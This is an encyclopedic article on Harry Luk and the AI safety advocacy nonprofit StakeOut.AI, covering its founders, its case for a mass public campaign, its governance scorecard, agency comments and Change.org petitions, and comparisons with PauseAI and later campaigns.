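# Harry Luk and the co-founding of StakeOut.AI

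## Harry Luk's career before, during and after StakeOut.AI

Harry Luk, who came from business, co-founded StakeOut.AI with the researcher Peter S. Park and a third person. The advocacy nonprofit campaigned in 2023 and early 2024 for laws to limit the risks of artificial intelligence. It tried to rouse the general public by warning about deepfakes (AI-made images, video or recordings that imitate a real person), job losses to AI, and superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most or all important mental tasks). The group dissolved in late February 2024 for lack of money.

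Luk looked for support mainly within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. EA has been a main source of money and staff for AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Luk announced StakeOut.AI on the EA Forum, a public site where EA members debate causes and announce new projects.

### Before StakeOut.AI

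Luk's only public remarks about an earlier career are a few sentences in that announcement. Luk recalled "the for-profit business world where I used to work" and its conferences, where a ten-minute conversation with someone more experienced could change the direction of a business initiative. The people who gave such advice were happy to be credited publicly. Luk was contrasting this with EA, where a co-founder of another nonprofit had advised StakeOut.AI not to name the people who had helped it, or at least to ask them first.

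Luk did not name an employer or industry, give dates, or say whether the initiatives were Luk's own or an employer's. Reports that Luk had a career in digital marketing and online business are unconfirmed, and other people share Luk's name.

Even attributing the business passage to Luk takes a small inference, because most of the announcement is written as "we". The first commenter thanked "Harry" for sharing it, and the author replied in the first person. The "I" is unlikely to be Park, because the text refers to him in the third person and he had spent the preceding years in universities. Other parts of the announcement may well be joint work.

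### The founders and their roles

The three founders started StakeOut.AI in 2023. By early November they had finished a governance scorecard that compared and rated proposals for regulating AI, in time for the first international AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, presented the scorecard there as part of a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

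Park also worked with Tegmark at MIT, as a postdoctoral fellow, according to the notes to *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)*, the first part of an Into AI Safety podcast interview about the group. He had graduated from Princeton in 2017, earned a doctorate at Harvard in 2023, and studied cognition in humans and AI.

Park seems to have been interested in campaigning before the group existed. Writing from a Harvard address, he had urged behavioral scientists to work on practical persuasion, movement-building and ways to recruit people who were making AI more capable into safety research. He wanted randomized trials of what worked. He and Tegmark also wrote a 2023 paper about how industries that harm the public weaken their critics, which Luk recommended in his announcement as the detailed case on corporate influence campaigns. Park therefore brought the group an account of how its opponents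 operate, academic standing and a connection to Tegmark, one of the best-known figures in the field.

Luk's role is harder to describe than Park's. The announcement calls Park "our director and co-founder", while the accounts of the group that name Luk say only "cofounder". Luk wrote to the EA community on the group's behalf, and Park gave the podcast interview, which runs to about three hours and 40 minutes. Luk may have run outreach and operations while Park handled research and the press. That would suit their backgrounds, but it is a guess, and with three founders the division of work was probably loose.

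Luk described a long round of consultation in which the founders spoke one-on-one with more than 100 people in EA, often for half an hour or less. He credited several of these talks with shaping the group's strategy. He had brought this habit from business conferences, but it worked less smoothly in EA because many people who encouraged the founders in private did not want their support known, for reasons related to the movement's attitude to mass campaigning.

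The third co-founder's name is no longer public. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, said it was removed because of the requirements of her current position.

### The launch and the closure

StakeOut.AI introduced itself to EA late in its short existence. Luk called the nonprofit "new" in the announcement but listed several months of finished projects, including the scorecard, so the post must be later than the November 2023 summit. February 2024 is the most likely date, because Luk asked readers to help get the group's petitions going, and the group opened one of them, *Ban Superintelligence*, on February 2. The post could be earlier, since Haimes's notes to Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (2)* show three petitions in all, and the other two could be older. If February is right, the group dissolved less than four weeks after its public launch.

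The founders partly chose that order of events. Luk wrote that they had spent their early months "prioritizing high-impact projects over fundraising", and gave this as the reason they had achievements to show. He then asked for donations in the same post. A group that puts off fundraising needs savings or a quick answer from a funder, and StakeOut.AI evidently had neither.

Haimes gave the bluntest account of the end in the notes to Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (3)*, where he wrote that StakeOut.AI had to dissolve "because no granter would fund them." He had put it more mildly in *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park*, his earlier announcement of the interview on the discussion site LessWrong, which blamed "funding pressures" and said that the group had dissolved recently. The first episode, *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)*, came out on March 4, 2024, so he was describing events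 about a week old.

Haimes had good access, having just interviewed Park at length, but he was also sympathetic to the group and sorry to see it close. He did not say which grantmakers the founders had approached, how much they had asked for, or what reasons they were given. Grantmakers may have rejected StakeOut.AI's strategy or team, or they may have received a late application from founders who had put off raising money until they urgently needed it. Haimes's wording suggests rejection and Luk's suggests delay, and both could be true. Luk had also apologized in the announcement for offering no cost-effectiveness estimate, which EA readers expect from a new project and a funder might well have wanted.

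Funding for this kind of work was scarce. AI safety nonprofits depended on a small number of grantmakers, and one of the largest sources of EA money had disappeared in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, which pressed US policymakers for laws against catastrophic AI risks, later shut down too. Hiring mistakes were partly to blame, but its defenders also faulted funders for preferring research to advocacy and setting an unreasonably high bar for advocacy projects. That complaint comes from the side that lost out, but it makes it more plausible that StakeOut.AI's founders were not entirely responsible for its trouble.

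### After StakeOut.AI

Haimes wrote in the spring of 2024 that all three founders were still doing useful work in their current roles, but he did not say what Luk's role was. Park remained in the postdoctoral position at MIT that he had held alongside his work at the nonprofit. Whether Luk also had other work when the nonprofit closed is unknown, and no later position of his is documented in connection with StakeOut.AI.

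The founders chose to post under their own names, and Luk acknowledged in the announcement that they "may face potential repercussions in the future" within EA for promoting a strategy that many there disliked. There is no public evidence on whether Luk faced any.

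## Luk's case for a mass public campaign, and the objections

Luk argued in his announcement that AI safety needed a mass public campaign. In his account, AI companies are racing to automate one human ability after another, with superintelligence as the goal, and nobody has solved the scientific problem of controlling such a system. Only legislation can keep the race from ending with people replaced, first in their jobs and then as a species. But the industry has enough money to distort lawmaking, so advocates need the public behind them. AI safety had traditionally relied on elite mobilization, the direct persuasion of officials, experts and company leaders.

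Luk claimed less for the strategy than the announcement's tone suggests. He wrote that mobilizing large numbers of ordinary people "may be able to augment" the elite approach. The founders promised to take advice from "inside game" people, who work with officials, and to hold back public pressure until policy specialists were ready to use it. They also preferred binding law and doubted the value of responsible scaling policies, in which companies set their own conditions for building more capable models.

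The announcement did not explain why officials already convinced by experts would still need to hear from the public. PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups that wants an international treaty to pause advanced AI development, offered a reason in a fundraising appeal in mid-2026. Its leaders described meeting Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, at a conference in Brussels, where she agreed with them but asked for more public support. They reasoned that a politician who accepts the argument must still oppose a fast-growing industry, and will probably wait unless voters care enough to remember the issue at an election. On this account, letters and marches show politicians who already agree with the experts that acting could win votes.

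### Telling the stories of people harmed by AI

StakeOut.AI planned to collect the stories of people whom AI had hurt and take them to those who could help: the press, governments and, most importantly for Luk, the public. The announcement gave the examples of women and girls whose likenesses appear in pornographic deepfakes, artists who lost work to systems trained on their pictures, and parents who fear that their children will have no economic role. People could submit incidents through an online form. The founders hoped to spread the stories through the media, webinars, content creators and professional associations whose members' jobs were at risk.

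Such stories can move people who would never read a paper on AI control, but those people would learn little about superintelligence from them. A government could ban sexual deepfakes and satisfy most of the people who had complained without slowing the AI race. Luk saw part of this problem and promised to be open about the group's several concerns, so that supporters would not feel they had been subjected to a "bait and switch".

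PauseAI has since had the same problem. In a comment on the 2026 appeal, a director of its Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. Another commenter, who had marched with the group in London, objected that its speaker there never mentioned extinction.

### Front groups and the Park–Tegmark model

The announcement warned that rich industries set up front groups, which are media, research and nonprofit organizations that look independent but work to silence an industry's victims. Luk recommended a paper on this point, *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023), which mostly addressed the broader question of why people who face a common threat from AI fail to unite against it.

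Their model treats the conflict as a series of battles between a "pro-human" movement with m parts and an "AI replacement" movement with n parts. The number s measures how much stronger the replacement side is in total. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and the odds in any battle follow the relative strength of the two parts that meet. The pro-human side wins the whole conflict if it gets n victories ahead before it falls m behind. In the simplest version its chance of doing so is

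q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)), where x = sm/n.

If the replacement side is four times as strong and has ten parts, the formula gives a united pro-human movement a 60% chance of winning, a movement in two parts 39%, and one in three parts 8%. At equal strength the order reverses, with 90% for a united movement and 97% for one in three parts, because a divided movement can survive more defeats. The argument for unity therefore depends on the industry being much stronger than the movement. Park and Tegmark considered this realistic, given the industry's resources and the steady improvement of AI.

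The second half of the paper asks when a member would agree to unite. Unity costs each member c now, and victory brings a benefit b in every later period, which the member discounts at rate r. A member refuses if (b/c) × (the gain in q) / (e^r − 1) is less than 1. Park and Tegmark derived five weaknesses from this condition:

- Myopic members discount the future too heavily.
- Naive members underrate the harm that AI will do to them.
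- Collaborationist members expect to gain if the industry wins.
- Defeatist members think the industry is unbeatable, so unity would change nothing.
- Complacent members think it is so weak that unity is unnecessary.

The best argument for Luk's storytelling method is that an illustrator who has already lost an income needs allies among people whose work AI has not yet taken, such as lawyers, who will help only if they recognize the threat as their own. The paper's most encouraging case is the Writers Guild of America, which won contractual protections against AI in 2023 after a 146-day strike. Park and Tegmark credited the win to the writers' decision to act early.

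The paper's evidence for the claim about front groups is weaker. Its two main examples come from other industries. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created Keep America Beautiful, whose anti-littering advertisements shifted responsibility for waste from producers to individuals. The plastics industry's trade body created the Council for Solid Waste Solutions to promote recycling, although scientists had warned executives in 1973 that sorting plastic was infeasible. For AI, Park and Tegmark cited only public remarks by industry leaders that could be divisive, and acknowledged that these do not prove an intent to divide. The announcement named no AI front group either. Luk's suspicion was reasonable given what other industries had done, but he presented it with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

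The broader warning about industry money has held up better. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a super PAC (a US committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its backers, who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, gave openly.

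Luk had also written that StakeOut.AI could never compete with the industry financially. That was true of a tiny nonprofit, but less true of the wider AI safety movement. By October 2026 the super PAC was reporting no new donations for the quarter, while committees that favored AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) described researchers, tech workers and individual donors backing candidates from both parties.

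Opponents now accuse safety advocates, too, of using front groups. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile commentary, called the group Humans First a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to win over conservatives. The accusation is not proof, but any campaign with EA donors should expect it.

### Could a mass campaign backfire?

One reader of Luk's announcement posted a "strong vote of no-confidence" in its authors and their strategy. The commenter allowed that rallying the public might make sense but said it could also cause a lot of harm, without describing that harm. The commenter later invited those who disagreed to argue back, but the surviving thread contains no reply from Luk or anyone else.

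Luk had tried to answer such worries in advance with a long list of promises. The founders would monitor polarization within and between countries, consider whether they were worsening an AI arms race, and look out for regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. They would keep their demands consistent and warn lawmakers that no single bill would solve everything. To their credit, some of these promises came from critics they had consulted. But most were promises to watch or think about a danger, and Luk did not say what the group would do if it saw one. The three founders would also have had little control over a movement as large as they wanted.

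A commenter on a later appeal by PauseAI relayed a more specific objection, that a movement builds political will which more skilled players then capture, as happened to a US regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Others replied that any attempt at regulation runs this risk, whether or not the public is involved, and that an unregulated race is hardly safer. PauseAI's answer was to organize around one demand that is hard to distort. StakeOut.AI's petition to ban superintelligence met that standard, but its motto, "The Right AI Laws, to Right Our Future", could have covered almost anything. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan grassroots group founded in January 2026, likewise listed the risk that volunteers might push for policies that do nothing about the dangers it cares about.

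Violence is a more serious risk. Some opponents of AI celebrated an attack on a chief executive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* later suggested that the attack may have been foreseeable, because specialists had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. If so, alarming the public is dangerous, but a well-organized mass movement is part of the remedy. This supports Luk's case only if the organizing keeps pace with the alarm, and StakeOut.AI had far too few staff to organize the audience it had in mind.

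Another objection concerns timing. In an undated reply to the question *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic accused the group of copying the climate movement without the same scientific consensus, which would make its protesters look like caricature doomsayers. The critic also disliked PauseAI's alliances with other opponents of AI. The prediction about public reaction has held up poorly. By November 2026, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026).

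### Asking for support without an estimate

Luk apologized for having no cost-effectiveness estimate, or even a probability of success, explaining that "there are no guarantees". The campaign might fail to move governments or to unite people behind the experts' warnings, and companies might disobey even good laws.

This was candid, but nobody had asked for a guarantee, and an estimate can account for uncertainty. Luk then asked readers to imagine the relief if the right laws removed the danger, an argument that would support almost any project with a small chance of preventing extinction. In fairness, a new campaign has no track record, its effect may depend on a political opening whose timing nobody can predict, and donors would have learned little from an invented figure. Even so, the founders could have given a budget, a target and some way to recognize failure.

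PauseAI's appeal shows what that might have looked like. Its leaders said that $300,000 a year would keep the organization running, about $1 million would let it grow as planned, and about $3.5 million would pay for regional organizers and advertising. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement in under two years. He did not estimate how much such a movement would reduce the risk from AI, the number a donor most needs. Still, the appeal was specific enough for readers to dispute. One reader guessed that US advocacy was about three times as likely as Australian advocacy to lead to a treaty, but admitted having no evidence for the ratio.

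### Who the united front was for

Luk called the campaign a "united front" and then listed the people it was not for, telling them to stop reading. They included anyone who did not mind "being enslaved by robot overlords", missed the days when only intellectual elites discussed AI safety, or thought the public too stupid for the truth. Luk also excluded those who insisted that the only way to prevent extinction was to work on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) while continuing to advance AI's capabilities.

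The EA Forum was an odd place for that list, because many of its readers worked on technical alignment or respected people who did, and the same post asked them for money and introductions. Park and Tegmark's model also counts against the list, since a movement facing a stronger opponent has the most to lose by turning away doubters. In the list's defense, a campaign has to take positions, and the first commenter broadly agreed with the points as Luk had put them. The critic who voted no confidence complained of "posturing".

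The same argument over tone continued in the comments on PauseAI's 2026 appeal, where several people who worked on AI safety objected to how the director of PauseAI US, a separate organization, attacked individuals by name. Her staff defended telling people who join AI companies that their choice is morally wrong.

However, a broad alliance is possible. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. This is close to the alliance Luk described, although signing a declaration requires much less of an organization than campaigning for it.

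The first commenter responded to the last item on Luk's list, indifference to the replacement of humans. The commenter wondered whether control of the future might shift, mostly peacefully, from biological humans to AI systems and digital humans over this century, and thought this "may well be good". Luk answered, "My beliefs are rooted in Christianity." Luk said they had not considered digital humans and would need more conversations, research and prayer before attempting a reply. For the moment, the campaign was for biological people, those "born into this world from a human womb", and Luk did not claim to know what would come later.

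Many people on the forum think a digital mind could matter morally as much as a human one, so the question was a natural one. Luk's reply left that issue open, and a campaign against superintelligence may not need to settle it. People who would welcome digital descendants can still object to companies forcing the change on everyone with systems that nobody can control. Luk was also gentler than Park and Tegmark, who had called for moral criticism of "collaborationists" such as the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who advocates handing the future to AI.

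### Was grassroots work taboo in EA?

Luk wrote that EA had "arguably" treated grassroots approaches to AI safety as taboo, and that people feared being seen as supporters would hurt their careers. He based this on more than 100 private conversations the founders had held. That is a lot of first-hand testimony, but outsiders cannot check it. Some of the people who encouraged the founders may have been polite, or may have liked the strategy but doubted this team.

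Other evidence supports at least the claim of neglect. A 2026 EA Forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, observed that almost no major AI safety organization had done any coalition-building or activism, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception its author knew of. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years. By comparison, Covarrubias (2026), in *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, announced two years of funding for a single organization that prepares people for AI safety careers. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates has an interest as the founder of Humans in Control, but the funding gap is too large to dismiss. The gap does not prove a taboo, because funders may have honestly judged that protests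 achieve little.

If there was a taboo, it had weakened by late 2026. Wiblin, who writes for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization at the center of EA, told readers that the public could probably influence AI more than the AI companies could. That same week, Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed Firebell, a group whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then warn others. Luk had risked their standing in EA by making a similar case less than three years earlier.

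### What public pressure had achieved by 2026

PauseAI is the closest thing to a test of Luk's strategy. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries and was receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month. Its German branch had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. That February, about 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI co-organized and called the largest AI safety protest to date. These are real results for the money, but the march was small for a cause with so much support in polls.

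Part of PauseAI's account is also disputed. Its leaders wrote that people who had come to London over present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The marcher who had criticized the London speech replied that nobody seemed to change their mind and that the organizers had agreed on the demand beforehand.

Another commenter questioned whether politicians need public pressure at all, noting that the US government had banned the AI model Fable when no visible constituency was asking for it. Fournes answered that one executive can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, whereas a lasting international treaty needs voters' support. That is plausible, but Fournes thereby concedes that governments sometimes act on AI without a movement. PauseAI was also poorly placed to influence the two countries that matter most, since it had no presence in China and left the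 United States to a separate group that shares its name.

American voters have begun to apply pressure anyway by backing limits on data centers in the November 2026 midterms, as Stan reported in *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash* (2026). This supports Luk's belief that ordinary people would act on AI if it touched their lives, although the votes were not about superintelligence. Wiblin thought the public already agreed with the warnings but did not yet rank them high enough to frighten politicians. Humans in Control hopes to change that by sending volunteers to question candidates in the next presidential primaries, according to its announcement on the EA Forum.

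PauseAI may not be able to help. Its leaders had warned that it would run out of money in October 2026, and a large donation was due to keep it running for two more months.

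## What StakeOut.AI did and what came of it

Luk's announcement listed five achievements from the group's first months: the governance scorecard, a webinar for Hollywood actors, comments to US government agencies, the circulation of open letters and petitions, and press interviews. Outside documents support most of the list, but they show that some items were small, and they rarely identify who in the group did the work.

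### The governance scorecard

The scorecard, the group's most substantial project, compares 17 proposals, from government policies to personal manifestos, on 12 yes-or-no criteria. It appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), dated October 30, two days before the UK summit opened.

Six criteria require binding rules: registration of AI systems, independent safety audits, a requirement that developers show their systems are safe, numerical limits on risk, liability for harm, and limits on computing power. Another requires specific safety measures, even if they are unenforceable. Three require that a proposal not exempt open-source models, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or military AI. The last two are that it calls for an international regulator and that it does not call for AI to replace humanity.

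The document prints ticks and crosses without totals. Adding up the ticks gives this ranking:

| Proposal | Criteria met (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" | 12 |
| Future of Life Institute's Safety Standards Policy; PauseAI's proposal; Treaty on AI Safety and Collaboration | 11 |
| Ditchley Declaration | 10 |
| GovAI's International AI Organization; "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" | 9 |
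| EU AI Act compromise proposal; AI Treaty open letter | 8 |
| Chinese AI policy | 7 |
| President Biden's executive order; French proposal to revise the EU AI Act | 6 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; UK government's "Emerging Processes" | 5 |
| Partnership on AI's deployment guidance | 4 |
| Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | 1 |
| Rich Sutton's "AI Succession" | 0 |

This is a ranking by strictness. No criterion covers whether governments could realistically adopt or enforce a proposal, which helps to explain why the most drastic one ranked first. A proposal can also earn ticks by not mentioning a subject. Anthropic's policy for its own models got four of its five ticks for things it does not do, such as exempting military AI.

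The six criteria on binding rules are more informative. Anthropic, the UK government and the Partnership on AI met none of them, and Biden's order met only the one on registration. The EU compromise met three. The French revision met the same three but exempted open-source and large language models, so it would not have covered the best-known AI products. For comparison, the scorecard marked the US regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power as meeting every criterion it applied to them.

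The Future of Life Institute used these results to argue that voluntary guidelines would fail under competitive pressure, and then presented its own policy. Developers would need a national authority's approval before training a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and an international agency's approval above 10²⁷. The institute marked its own proposal down only on compute limits, presumably because the thresholds trigger approval and do not cap computing power. The scorecard is not a neutral assessment, since an advocacy group can be expected to rate its own proposal highly.

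The scorecard probably reached the institute through Park, who worked with Tegmark, one of its co-founders. The document ends by thanking "Dr. Peter Park from MIT" for the underlying research but doesn't mention StakeOut.AI or Luk. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) likewise describes the scorecard as something the institute produced, shortly before the meeting and separately from its main recommendations.

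Luk wrote only that the group had "researched" the scorecard, which is fair if Park did the research on its behalf. But an official who read the document in November 2023 would not have learned that StakeOut.AI existed. The claim that Tegmark presented the scorecard at the summit is based on Luk's announcement. The document describes the debate before the summit and does not mention a presentation.

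### Actors, agencies and open letters

Much less is known about the webinar. Luk wrote that it informed Hollywood actors about the threat advanced AI posed to their jobs and safety, and Park spent about two and a half minutes on it in the Into AI Safety interview. Neither the announcement nor the show notes give a date, an attendance figure or a partner organization. Actors were a sensible audience because they bargain with the same studios as the Writers Guild, whose strike was Park and Tegmark's best example of workers resisting AI in time.

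The comments to government agencies are easier to confirm. US agencies often ask for public comment before they write rules or guidance, and StakeOut.AI answered three such requests. The Copyright Office (2023) asked for views on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models, how much developers should disclose about that use, and the legal status of the models' output. These questions were directly relevant to the artists whose stories Luk wanted to publicize.

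The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, asked more narrowly for comments by December 5 on a draft memorandum about how agencies should manage their own use of AI (*Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, 2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, asked for help with the tasks Biden's executive order had given it. It was interested in managing the risks of generative AI and in ways to test systems, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws (NIST, 2023).

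Into AI Safety links to the group's comments to the Copyright Office and OMB. NIST lists a comment from StakeOut.AI dated January 31, 2024, one of about 240 the agency received. Others came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and from better-established safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety.

The NIST date also supports a February date for Luk's announcement, which already counted NIST among the agencies StakeOut.AI had written to.

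Anyone can send a comment, so these three show diligence more than influence. There is no public evidence that an agency changed anything in response, and President Trump revoked the order behind NIST's request in January 2025. None of the three requests covered the question that mattered most to the group, whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence.

Luk claimed to have circulated open letters, not to have written them. The Into AI Safety notes link to two texts, the AI Treaty open letter and the proposed Treaty on AI Safety and Collaboration. According to the scorecard, both call for an international regulator and limits on computing power. The group was therefore promoting two proposals that its own research had rated, which is another reason to read the scorecard as advocacy. The number of signatures the group brought in is unknown.

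Haimes also credited StakeOut.AI with helping to pass the EU AI Act. Luk's list does not include this, and the interview notes support it only with links to coverage of the negotiations and the industry's lobbying.

### The *New York Times* column

StakeOut.AI appeared briefly in the *New York Times*. The columnist Kevin Roose had written about effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible without restrictions. His column ran on December 10, 2023, and the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World summarized it the same day in *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023).

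In his column, reprinted under the title *The Automation Race*, Roose described an e/acc party in a San Francisco nightclub and the movement's growing support among investors such as Marc Andreessen. He quoted Park, whom he introduced as an MIT researcher and the director of StakeOut.AI, as calling e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI." Luk does not appear in the column.

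The announcement described this inaccurately. It said the group had used the newspaper to oppose unnamed industry leaders for thinking that "humanity should roll over and let the robots overtake us". No industry leader says that in the column. The quotation is a slightly altered version of Roose's own words, from a sentence about an idea that critics of e/acc dislike.

Luk could instead have quoted a similar line that the movement's founders did write, that they hoped to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". The group also used the false quotation in one of its petitions. The error is small, but in the same announcement Luk promised not to misrepresent things and named telling the truth as the one area where StakeOut.AI could compete with the industry.

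Luk mentioned other interviews "around the world" without naming any.

### Three petitions on Change.org

The petitions were the most direct test of whether the group could reach the public. Luk promised to collect signatures until the petitions reached "critical mass" and then take them to lawmakers, but did not say how many signatures would be enough. Into AI Safety confirms that StakeOut.AI started all three petitions. They name the group but no individual author, so Luk's part in writing them is unknown.

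The petition *Right AI Laws, to Right Our Future* asks for general AI safety laws that would keep AI from replacing humans, require its use to be ethical and transparent, heavily punish malicious uses, and protect people against AI-driven cyberattacks. It names no bill or regulator. StakeOut.AI had already helped compare 17 proposals on registration, audits and computing power, but it did not ask the public to support any of these measures.

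Some of the petition's evidence is also poor. It twice quotes Ameca, a humanoid robot, as having dark thoughts about robots replacing humans, and presents this as an admission. A language model can produce such a sentence on request, so the quotation is not evidence of what AI will do. By May 2026 the petition had 131 signatures.

*Is Deepfake Illegal?* is more specific. It calls for laws against making or distributing a deepfake without the explicit consent of everyone involved, because of the harm deepfakes do through pornography, fraud, blackmail and false evidence. Elsewhere it demands a ban on the technology itself, which would also rule out consensual uses.

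The petition rejects better detection as the solution, citing a study in which 27% to 50% of respondents failed to identify deepfakes correctly even when asked to look for them. But the study tested people, and detection software might do better. A stronger argument is that a pornographic deepfake humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. Detection would still matter under a ban, since police and courts would have to determine which recordings were illegal.

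This petition had 200 signatures in May 2026. In May 2025, the United States made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, but there is no evidence that StakeOut.AI's campaign contributed to the law.

The third, *Ban Superintelligence*, calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Development could resume only after standards were adopted that scientists had shown would keep such systems controllable and acting in humanity's interest. A list of "synonyms" at the end extends the moratorium beyond superintelligence to human-level AI and to "advanced AI", which it defines only as systems far beyond those of the day. StakeOut.AI addressed the petition to President Biden and the United Nations, and in April 2026 Change.org still showed both as "awaiting response".

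By then it had 1,497 signatures. The three petitions together had about 1,800, counting people once for each petition they signed. That is not a critical mass by any reasonable definition. The total must have been lower when the group closed, because people were still signing in 2026.

Luk's plan relied on stories of present-day harm to win people over. Yet of the three petitions, the one about human extinction drew more than seven times as many signatures as the one about deepfakes, though both had the same sponsor and were on Change.org. This difference is weak evidence against the plan, because Change.org may have promoted the extinction petition more, or later news about superintelligence may have sent people to it.

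The comments under *Ban Superintelligence* also offer Luk some support. Some people evidently signed this petition about extinction because they were worried about their own livelihoods. One featured signer was a young artist horrified by the thought of a future without creative work, and another had always dreamed of a creative career. A third wanted nobody to build superintelligence, even a "good" one.

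### Comparison with the *Statement on Superintelligence*

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a similar demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, about 48 times as many as StakeOut.AI's petition had three months earlier. The campaign group Ekō collected 5,000 of the statement's signatures through its own version.

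The two texts differ in ways that may have affected the numbers. Signers of the Statement endorse a single sentence, while *Ban Superintelligence* is a long document that also covers privacy, autonomous weapons and misinformation, and calls e/acc a "pro-human-replacement cult". Someone who opposed superintelligence could easily have disliked one of those passages. Surprisingly, only the Statement makes public consent a condition for lifting the ban. The grassroots group asked for public discussion but based the decision on scientific standards.

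The gap suggests that the demand itself did not hold the petition back, at least by 2025, since tens of thousands of people were willing to sign something close to it. The gap is much weaker evidence of how well Luk and the other founders campaigned, because the two appeals had such different advantages.

The Future of Life Institute had already gathered more than 30,000 signatures for its March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. The Statement's early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose names gave journalists a reason to cover it. The Statement also came out 20 months after StakeOut.AI's petition. By then, many more people had used AI and heard warnings about it. StakeOut.AI closed soon after opening its petition.

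More funding might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison cannot show by how much. The Future of Life Institute presented its Statement as a way to publicize opposition among experts and public figures, and the public could then add their names. This is closer to Luk's modest claim that public mobilization can add to elite mobilization than to the idea of a movement built from the grassroots up. It also suggests that a small group needs well-known supporters early. StakeOut.AI had one in Tegmark, who had helped its scorecard reach a much larger audience, but there is no sign that he did the same for its petitions.
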